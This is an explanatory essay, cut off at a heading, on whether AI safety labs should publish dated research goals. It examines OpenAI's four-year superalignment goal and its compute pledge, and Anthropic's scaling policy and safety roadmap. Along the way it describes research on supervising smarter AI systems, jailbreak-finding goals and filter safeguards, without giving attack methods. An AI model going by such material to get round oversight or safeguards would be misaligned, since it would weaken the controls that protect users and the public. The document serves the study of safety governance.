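# Whether AI safety organizations should announce public research deadlines

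## What is a public research deadline, and who in AI safety has set one?

A public research deadline, in the strict sense, is a published statement that an organization will reach a named research result by a named date. AI safety is research that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' wishes. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it aimed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people within four years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published dated safety goals since February 2026.

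Several of the dates are now close. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) has goals due on 15 December 2026, 1 and 15 January 2027, and 1 July 2027. OpenAI's four-year deadline falls a few days later, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set a further research goal for 2027. Anthropic sees reason to hurry because it considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, including in AI research. It expects to have reached most of the Roadmap's goals by then. If its systems do advance that fast, a safety result that is a year late may arrive after the systems it was needed for.

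The terms alignment and interpretability recur in these announcements. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is an open problem for very capable systems because, as OpenAI argued in 2023, current methods rely on human supervision, and people cannot reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers need it because they do not write a model's rules by hand. Training produces billions of numbers, and nobody can tell just by reading them why the model chose one word over another.

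Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) is its published policy for managing severe risks as its models grow more capable. The first version came out in September 2023. Version 3.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and includes the Roadmap as a section.

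### Goals, commitments, forecasts and triggers

When frontier labs mention a year, they are usually making a weaker statement than a promise, though readers often take it for one. One important kind of safety promise includes no year.

A dated goal is a target that an organization aims to meet by a certain date but does not promise to meet. OpenAI set one in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), where it described its goal as solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed". OpenAI would therefore miss its target, but not break a promise, if the problem were still unsolved in July 2027.

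A commitment is a statement that the organization will do something, so the organization breaks its word if it fails to. OpenAI made one in the same announcement when it said it was dedicating to the problem, over four years, 20% of the compute (processing power) it had secured to date. Failing to solve a research problem can be excused if the research turns out to be harder than anyone thought, but a company that controls its own chips can't blame scientific difficulty for not providing them.

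A forecast is a statement of what the speaker thinks will happen. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Earlier in the essay, he said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The two passages describe slightly different achievements, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone who quotes 2027 as Amodei's prediction for the larger one is off by at least three years.

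A capability-triggered rule takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of capability, whatever the date. Anthropic, for example, is watching for the point at which its models could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make and use chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. If it decides that a model has reached that point, it will extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider set of uses. That could happen next month or never. Such a rule is attractive because it adjusts to the pace of AI progress, which nobody can predict well. A date that looked prudent when chosen may prove far too late.

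A deadline can also mix these kinds. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pre-training (the first, long phase of training) for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security progress by January was not good enough. This conditional date applies to the start of a model's training, not the end of a piece of research.

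The kinds are often confused. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive presented two more dates on a livestream on 28 October 2025. According to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025), the company was "aiming to build" an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A journalist at The Information called the same two dates a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The difference matters because a missed prediction counts against the forecaster's judgement, while a missed goal may only show that the goal was hard.

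It is unclear whether the Roadmap's entries are goals or commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog commentary by thezvi, describes the Roadmap as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic's own framing mostly supports that reading. The company warns that its roadmaps may change, though it also says it will strive not to weaken a goal merely because it could not deliver. Some entries are much firmer. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that by 30 September it "will develop a prototype" of provable inference, a technique for signing a model's outputs so that they can be traced to one particular set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That sentence alone would be a public research deadline in the strict sense, but the warning at the top of the page makes it closer to a dated goal. Because the wording varies like this, disputes about "deadlines"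 in AI safety are usually about dated goals, and a fair judgement of a miss has to begin with what the organization wrote.

### The four parts of a deadline

A complete deadline has a deliverable, a date, a test of success and a stated response to a miss, such as publishing an explanation or holding back a product. The test lets two people who distrust each other agree on whether the organization delivered.

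One of the Roadmap's early goals had an unusually clear test of success. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February 2026 the company set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The method was to target the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic would then write a report on whether its internal findings were more substantial in aggregate than those of all participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. It put its confidence at "moderate" because this was a research problem and progress might be hard to predict. That rating is in effect a small forecast, from which readers can judge in advance how surprising a failure would be. Anthropic did not specify in the entry how it would respond to a miss, so only the Roadmap's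 general assurance applied, that it would report whether it had achieved each goal.

By contrast, another Roadmap goal is for Anthropic to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a policy framework for targeting the pace of AI development or its reasons for deciding against one. Because publishing the reasons also meets the goal, the goal is very hard to miss. Outsiders still benefit, since they can expect a document by a known date.

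OpenAI put all four parts of its 2023 goal in writing. A footnote to the announcement set the test, which was to produce evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that OpenAI had solved the problem. The same footnote gave the response, a hope that if OpenAI fell short of very high confidence, its findings would let it and the community "plan appropriately". Both parts are loose, because OpenAI did not say who would speak for the community and did not commit to any action if it fell short. Readers in 2027 can at least judge the work against a standard that OpenAI chose.

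The compute pledge in that announcement included no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping it. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team that was supposed to receive the chips. One of them said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. All the sources, who spoke anonymously, agreed that the team had received nothing close to 20%. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Even if the sources are right, OpenAI could technically have been on schedule under the last reading, which allowed it to give the team little compute for three years. An agreed yearly figure would have let the team, or anyone outside with access to the numbers, show in the first year that OpenAI was falling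 behind.

The date can be vague too. In Amodei's interpretability goal, "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, a difference of twelve months. He also didn't list the problems that "most" refers to. Without a date, a deliverable becomes an aspiration. For example, the first pillar of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", with no date by which to judge it late.

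But an organization can act promptly without setting a date. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that it had begun working with them by late November. The goal due on 15 December is a related written proposal for how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators.

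### The main cases

The most important announcements here come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's interpretability goal dates from 24 April 2025, and *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported it the next day. OpenAI's two later dates concern what its models can do and are only partly safety goals. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety or alignment researcher, and its 2023 plan already depended on building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher.

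| Organization | What it announced | Announced | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Superalignment: solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | 5 July 2023 | July 2027 | Date still ahead; OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems | 24 April 2025 | "By 2027" | Open |
| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap: a list of dated goals, mainly on security, safeguards, alignment and policy | February 2026 | Current goals: 15 December 2026 to 1 July 2027 | At the October update: four earlier goals completed by Anthropic's own account, one retired, five current |
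| OpenAI | Automated AI research intern | 28 October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | 28 October 2025 | March 2028 | In progress |

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared the intern goal met. OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The researcher due in 2028 would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's agents were some way from that in the autumn. A November sequel to *Research acceleration* estimated that in October they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March.

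The Roadmap's entries are mostly smaller pieces of work than the other cases, with dates a few months to a year and a half away. Several are not research results in the ordinary sense. The five current goals include hardening Anthropic's internal security, keeping central records of its AI development, and completing the two policy documents due in December and January. In October, Anthropic retired the goal that dealt directly with alignment, saying it wanted to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment.

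### The claimed benefits and the feared costs

One argument for announcing dates is that they create urgency. Anthropic hopes its Roadmap will be a forcing function, something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off, because many of the goals need cooperation between departments with separate reporting lines. Does a public date make an organization work faster? OpenAI's 2023 announcement was also a job advertisement, aimed partly at machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment. Did the four-year goal attract talented people, and did they stay? A published date should also give outsiders something to check, but can they hold a company to it when the company writes the goal, grades the result and may change the date? One argument against dates is that researchers under a deadline may pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the result they want, and end up goodharting,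 which means meeting the target but losing its purpose. How often does that happen? Can a dated goal become safety-washing, which presents work as safety work, or a company as safe, beyond what the facts support? And since research is hard to schedule, how likely is an organization that names a date to have promised too much, and how much credibility does it lose if it misses the date?

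## What did OpenAI's four-year alignment deadline attract, and what became of it?

OpenAI gave itself four years to solve superintelligence alignment and dissolved the team responsible after ten months. In those ten months, it recruited some researchers, opened a $10 million grant programme and published some research. The deadline's effect is hard to isolate because OpenAI announced so much else alongside it, though supporters of bold deadlines could cite the case as evidence that such deadlines attract talent and money.

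Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist, wrote the announcement of 5 July 2023 and led the new team, Superalignment. They believed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade. Their second sentence begins, "To solve this problem within four years, we're starting a new team". They acknowledged only much further down that OpenAI might not succeed, so anyone who read just the opening could have mistaken the goal for a promise.

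In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever said they had aimed at superintelligence instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person, because they were unsure how fast the technology would develop and so chose the harder target. They were optimistic because many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could already study much of the problem on existing models. These are reasons to think the problem can be solved, but they don't show that four years would be enough.

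### Leike's reasons for four years

Soon after the announcement, Filan asked Leike about the date in the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Leike said the team wanted a goal that was very ambitious but felt achievable, and a result that would still be useful if AI improved very quickly over the next few years. The date therefore depended as much on a guess about AI progress as on the research itself.

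Leike then worked backwards from mid-2027. If AI models were capable enough, he wanted the automated alignment researcher to be mostly done by the end of the third year. This AI system would gradually take over alignment tasks until it did 99% or 99.9% of them. By the end of the second year, in mid-2025, he wanted to know which techniques would make it trustworthy enough to be given a lot of work. That left about two years for the unsolved research problems, after which most of the remaining work would be engineering.

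The fourth year was the vaguest part of the plan. The automated researcher would spend it working out how to align systems much smarter than itself. Leike told Filan that he didn't know what a solution would look like and didn't think anyone did. In Wiblin (2023), *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe*, an interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Leike said people might never need to solve the whole problem themselves. They would only have to align the next generation of AI, which could then align the one after it, and so on. If so, the four-year goal was to build something trustworthy in three years and hope that it could do the rest in one.

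Leike expected the date to move with AI progress, in effect using it to stand in for a level of AI capability. OpenAI had tried to use GPT-4, its best model at the time, for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to be very useful. If progress slowed and models stayed that weak, he said, the project might take longer, but "for the best reasons", because the danger would be further off too. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive sooner than 2027, the team would have to adapt its plan.

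When Filan asked what would happen if the models were good enough but the alignment research was not, Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal. "We are accountable to that goal," he said. Depending on the state of the world, OpenAI might then find a way to get more time or change its approach. He conceded that this was a high-level answer, but thought even a failure would be useful evidence, since experts disagreed about how hard the problem was.

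He was more worried about an unclear result. He imagined a company with a capable system that was probably aligned, a few experts who were still concerned, and revenue of perhaps a billion dollars a week if it deployed the system. The experts would ask for a week's delay, then another, and the commercial pressure would grow each time. His remedy was to get very good at measuring how aligned a system is. The pressure he described would come at the end of the project, when there was a finished system to sell, but by his own account the team was losing out to products within the first year.

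### What the 20% meant

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date toward the goal. Leike told Filan that the figure had to be large enough to show the company was serious, but that a much larger one would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could keep the pledge and still train frontier models. He thought the pledge was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly more than all the others combined.

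He also defined "secured to date" as everything OpenAI had access to at that moment plus what it had on order, so the pledge was a fixed amount, set in July 2023. He said the team might need much less, or might need more and have to ask for it.

Others understood the compute pledge differently. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which seems to count chips that the company did not yet have. In a newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". OpenAI's sentence was easy to misread, because "over the next four years" could describe either when it would secure the chips or when it would use them.

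The difference is large for a fast-growing company. If OpenAI had 100 chips in July 2023 and 1,000 in 2027, then on Leike's definition it promised alignment 20 chips, or 2% of the 2027 total. Someone who expected 20% of whatever OpenAI had at the time would expect 200 chips in 2027.

It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI had pledged it to the problem of aligning superintelligence, though most people assumed it was for the Superalignment team. OpenAI called that team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted chips that other teams used for related work, and nobody outside the company could have checked whether the count was fair.

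### Did the date attract talent?

A public deadline could help with recruitment by showing researchers that the employer thinks the problem is solvable, which matters in a field that many people regard as hopeless or purely philosophical. It also gives the job an end, which may appeal to someone reluctant to leave a successful career for good. And because a public failure would be embarrassing, candidates may infer that the company means to support the work.

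OpenAI aimed its pitch at exactly these people, telling them "this is your time to make the switch!"

Leike's account of why people were interested offers some evidence that the deadline helped. He told Wiblin that people were excited about the research problems, and that the announcement had shown OpenAI was serious, wanted a very strong team and was trying to make a lot of progress quickly. The four-year goal surely contributed to that impression. But he also credited the success of ChatGPT, which had convinced people that there was something real in the alignment problem, and said the machine-learning community had become much more interested over the previous six months or so, a period that began well before the announcement.

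A modest number of people joined the team. Leike told Filan that it had about 20 members and might have 30 by the end of 2023. It had about 25 when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, according to Kahn, a net gain of about five in ten months. Some members had probably left by then, so OpenAI may have hired more than five, but these figures don't suggest that the deadline set off a rush into the field.

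Many of the original 20 were not new to alignment either. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new one. He told Filan that half of the old team had worked on OpenAI's current models and the other half on alignment problems that did not exist yet. Work on current models had spread to many other teams after ChatGPT's success, and the forward-looking half was now "basically what the superalignment team does". To that extent, OpenAI had given an existing group a new name, a co-founder as co-leader, a deadline and a promise of chips.

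The researchers who joined might have come without the deadline. Some may have wanted to work with Sutskever, one of the best-known people in the field, or to use the promised compute, which few employers could match. Others may have come for the pay or because of the attention ChatGPT had brought OpenAI. OpenAI announced the leaders, the compute and the deadline on the same day, so the timing of applications cannot show which of them mattered. Testing the deadline's effect would require a similar offer without one.

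### The grants

In December 2023, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was especially keen to bring new people into the field.

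The launch text does not mention the four-year goal. The July announcement had said that superintelligence could arrive "this decade", but the grants page said "within the next 10 years", which allows several more years. OpenAI asked little of grantees beyond the research, a brief email each quarter, and public results at the end of the grant. They could talk to OpenAI's researchers in a shared online workspace.

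Demand for OpenAI's grants was high even though the pitch didn't mention a deadline. Northwestern University told its researchers that applications closed on 18 February 2024. The University of Oxford announced in November 2024 that it had won a grant, and its Department of Engineering Science's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) put the acceptance rate below 2%. Winners have a reason to emphasize how selective a grant was, but if the figure is right, there were more than 50 applications for each award. If OpenAI spent the full $10 million within its stated limits, it made between 5 and 100 awards, which implies at least 250 applications, and more than 5,000 if every award was the smallest possible.

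Applicants may well have known about the four-year goal, and it may have influenced them, but $100,000 or more for work on an interesting problem, with very little paperwork, is enough to explain why they applied. The goal may have contributed more to the programme's existence than to the number of applicants. OpenAI described the grants as part of its Superalignment project, and without that project there might have been no such programme for Schmidt to join.

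The grants also outlasted the team. Six months after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, Oxford announced its grant, which funds a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, to study the internal reasoning of language models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which is about governance rather than model internals, lists a Superalignment grant among one author's sources of support. Unlike the team's own researchers, people who had already been awarded grants could continue their work whatever happened inside OpenAI.

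### The research

The plan relied on a few lines of research, and OpenAI published work on at least two of them after the announcement. Both deal with how people can supervise an AI system whose work they can't fully check.

The team's best-known result came out in December 2023. Kahn describes it as getting a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one. The weaker model stands in for a human trying to supervise something smarter. Leike had outlined an early version of the idea to Filan, in which researchers label the problems that a small model gets right as "easy", then look for ways to make a large model do well on the whole set, including the hard problems. If a large model can learn from easy examples to do hard tasks in the way its supervisors intended, people might be able to train systems on work that they can't check.

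The other line was scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge the work of other AI. For example, one model writes some code, a second model writes a critique of it, and a person decides whether the critique is right. People are much better at confirming a bug that somebody has pointed out than at finding one themselves. To test this approach, researchers plant a subtle flaw in an answer and measure how often people find it with and without AI help. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied the idea to AI-written code at OpenAI. It came out after the team had gone and thanked Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment".

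Part of this programme was older than the deadline. Leike told Filan that OpenAI had published a paper on AI-written critiques in 2022 and another in early 2023 in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of what individual units inside a smaller model respond to. He described the project behind the December paper as something OpenAI had "started recently" but did not link it to the deadline. At most, the published work shows that a small team produced respectable research in less than a year. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had stymied the team's more ambitious ideas.

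### How the team ended

OpenAI had promised compute over four years, but according to Kahn, Superalignment received its chips through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Teams could request extra capacity for new projects between budgets, but Kahn's sources said senior staff routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

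daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, later reported that the team got only 1–2% of compute, at most a tenth of the 20% pledged. This matches the slowest schedule that Kahn's source had suggested, which left most of the compute to the fourth year, from July 2026 to July 2027, long after the team was gone.

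Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute problems began. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Five sources said that the compute problems got worse after this. They thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Another source said that the problems had existed from the start. The five accounts suggest that the pledge depended on Sutskever's standing with his colleagues, while the other suggests that it had little force even when he was there.

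Sutskever announced in the middle of May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. In posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" over the previous few months (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

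Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly, thanking Leike and saying they needed to keep improving their safety work. Kahn reported that the approach they described emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future models safe. According to Kahn's sources, the company had been refusing the Superalignment team chips for months before this reply, so the team's end may not have been a scientific judgement that testing was the better way to make AI safe.

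More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained. He thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI focused more on products. He had left because he distrusted the company, which may have coloured his explanation, and his count covers more than the Superalignment team. Individual departures are easier to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* thanks four colleagues for detailed feedback, and by late August three of them, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and John Schulman, had left. Burns had led the project that Leike described to Filan as the start of the work on easy and hard problems.

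Kokotajlo told Goldman that some who stayed at OpenAI had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record. Research on superintelligence alignment may have continued on a fair scale, but once the team was gone, nobody was assigned to meet the four-year goal.

### Who is responsible for July 2027 now?

It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI has taken responsibility for the deadline. Leike said on a podcast that the company would tell the public if it missed the deadline, but he has since left. In the announcement itself, OpenAI said only that it hoped its findings would help people plan if it fell short.

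Two later reported changes to OpenAI's safety organization do not settle the matter, because neither involves a group assigned to solve superintelligence alignment by summer 2027. According to Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI dismette il team sulla missione aziendale*, the company broke up a team of six or seven called Mission Alignment in February 2026. Despite its name, the team's job was to help employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a dispute over whether OpenAI still has a team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

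OpenAI's newer targets suggest that Leike's schedule has slipped. He wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly done by mid-2026. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed only a research intern that works under human direction, and it expects a full automated AI researcher in March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment deadline. Leike told Wiblin that building a system that was good at machine-learning research was not Superalignment's job, and that he expected others to do it anyway. His team was supposed to make sure that people could trust the system's alignment research, and OpenAI's later dates set no deadline for that. The slip is therefore not clearly the delay "for the best reasons" that he had allowed for, in which the models are not yet good enough.

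### What failed?

OpenAI's support for the team failed within the first year, with no sign that the research had hit a dead end. The company gave the team a small part of the compute that outsiders thought it had promised and refused requests for more, and both of the team's leaders left. The team disbanded more than a year before mid-2025, when Leike first expected to know whether he had the right techniques, so nobody can say that the plan would have worked with 20% of the compute. Many people thought four years was far too short, and critics such as Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, objected to the whole approach.

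The deadline did not cause the failure, but it did not help prevent it. The announcement included no interim milestones, and Leike mentioned his two-year and three-year targets only when Filan asked. Because everything was due in July 2027, a manager could turn down a request for chips in early 2024 without visibly missing a target.

The case gives only weak support to the claim that deadlines attract talent. The deadline probably helped OpenAI recruit some people by making it look serious. But researchers who change fields because a company seems committed have good reason to leave if they find that it isn't, and several at OpenAI did. An organization that uses a deadline to recruit should therefore secure the resources before announcing it.

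## Does a public date make an organization work faster?

A published target with no date made Anthropic work faster on at least one safety problem. OpenAI set a four-year goal, but senior staff still refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips. The date may matter less than whether the company's leaders back the target and whether the people doing the work think they can reach it. Experiments by psychologists and economists on goals and deadlines have had mixed results.

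### How a published target could speed up work

Most safety measures need help from people who don't work on safety. Researchers can invent a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, for example, but other engineers have to build it into the product, keep it fast and deal with customers who complain. Those engineers may have nothing against the filter but have more urgent work to do, and if enough of them are in that position, the company never finishes it.

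A public target first has to become common knowledge inside the company, which means that everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does too. An engineer who gets a request from the safety team then knows that the company's leaders care about it. When someone wants to do something that endangers the target, such as weakening the filter to save money, colleagues object. If they can't settle the matter, they escalate it to a senior manager who would have to explain missing the target. After a few of these arguments, people outside the safety team expect to lose them and start making time for the team's requests.

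A company could get much of this effect from an internal memo. Publishing the target adds the risk of embarrassment, because outsiders can notice if the company drops it. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap and gives the full version to every full-time employee.

### What happened at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky gives the fullest account of this mechanism at work. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitch it to companies. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0. When that version came out in February 2026, he published a long personal explanation of the change. Some readers saw the change as a broken promise.

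Karnofsky saw the policy's effects from the inside, but he was defending a replacement he had designed, so his criticisms of the old targets help his case. His praise for them also helps it, since the Roadmap relies on the same mechanism. He admits several doubts that weaken his argument, which makes his account more believable.

Under the earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each stricter level took effect when a model reached a specified capability, which Anthropic (2026) calls an if-then commitment. ASL-3, the first demanding level, had a deployment standard, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and a security standard to prevent theft of the model's weights.

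Karnofsky believes that the deployment standard made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks on these topics than they would have been without a very similar policy. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy pressured them to solve the problem.

Much of the work came after the invention of the classifiers. Engineers had to run them in Anthropic's live systems without making those systems slow or expensive, and update the systems whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and decided which customers to exempt. Partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, took part in decisions that could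 weaken the protections and met regularly with people from many departments. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, about 20 months after it published the first version of the policy.

Publication itself seems to have discouraged changes that increased risk, though it did not forbid any. In May 2025 Anthropic released a report explaining why it thought the safeguards met the standard. After that, according to Karnofsky, when somebody proposed changing a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

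Nobody knows how resistant Claude would be to jailbreaks if Anthropic had never adopted the policy. Some other companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic's policy may have encouraged them, or they might have built the filters anyway once their models became capable enough. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the result was worth the attention it got.

The security standard had more mixed effects. It prompted a company-wide effort and led Anthropic to expand its security capacity, which Karnofsky thinks was good. But much of the effort went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make it slow to copy files as large as a model's weights. He considers these limits a reasonable bet but worries that they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected Anthropic against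 a wider range of attacks.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he thinks Anthropic probably met this easier version even without the data limits.

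The next level, ASL-4, was even further away. Anthropic had left it largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details later, but staff generally understood that the company would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. In February 2026 its leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such strong defences by then unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

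According to Karnofsky, the urgency and focus of the ASL-3 effort did not carry over to ASL-4. Anthropic could try long-shot projects that would probably waste resources, or improve its security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. The policy implied that the company would have to stop or slow down if it fell short of ASL-4, a much heavier penalty than embarrassment, but this did not make people work harder.

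### Ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial

Karnofsky concludes that the best forcing functions set a target that is ambitious but achievable. He says he would run a 5K faster trying to beat his own best time than trying to break the world record. No amount of extra effort would let an ordinary runner break the world record, so trying harder would never seem worthwhile during the race.

Karnofsky also wants targets to be robustly beneficial, meaning that they should still look like a good use of people's time if circumstances change. If a target makes a company work faster but was badly chosen, the company works faster on the wrong thing. He is not certain that Anthropic's jailbreak target is robustly beneficial, because moderate resistance to jailbreaks on many topics might be worth more than strong resistance on a few.

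When Karnofsky and his colleagues chose goals for the Roadmap, they asked who would need to help with each one and whether those people thought it was feasible. They also tried to imagine situations in which they would regret committing to each goal. This should produce goals that people take seriously, but the people judging feasibility may also have to do the work, which gives them a reason to ask for easier goals.

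The protection a dangerous model needs doesn't depend on what its developer finds achievable. Anthropic had based its ASL targets on what would keep the risk low, but it based its Roadmap goals on what it thought it could do. A company could work quickly, meet every achievable goal and still be unprotected against the attackers who worried it most. Anthropic acknowledges this gap by listing separately the measures it thinks the whole industry would need. The Roadmap goals can therefore speed up work without ensuring that the work will be enough.

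### Why the evidence transfers only in part

The old targets depended on what a model could do, so Anthropic's experience with them is only indirect evidence about calendar dates. A date has the advantage that nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. Anthropic reports that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models came close to them, and the available tests could not settle whether they had crossed.

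This ambiguity became a problem once crossing a threshold would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. If the company had declared that a model required ASL-4, its policy would have obliged it to slow down or stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were not yet that capable, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A team with a fixed date doesn't have this reason to play down what its model can do.

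Capability thresholds also had an advantage that the Roadmap's dates lack. Anthropic treated the safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models, so anyone who wanted the next model out had a reason to help finish the filters. In practice, the jailbreak team's deadline moved with the product schedule, and the whole company had a stake in meeting it. If the company misses a Roadmap date, it can still launch its models. The likely consequences are some public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews for the people responsible.

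Karnofsky thinks this may be enough. He says staff never sacrificed everything else to meet the old targets, and that most of the policy's force came from everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed those targets. He also expects more specific and realistic goals to make up for the weaker penalty. But people inside Anthropic have questioned whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments, and Karnofsky accepts that the question is open.

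Anthropic does not think every safety project needs a public date. In May 2026 it was starting a major project to improve how it retains data from certain future models, and it considered adding a dated goal for the project to the Roadmap. It decided not to, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. Work that senior managers already support may gain little from a public date. A date should matter most for work that needs help from many departments but that none of them would choose to do first.

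### Experiments on goals and deadlines

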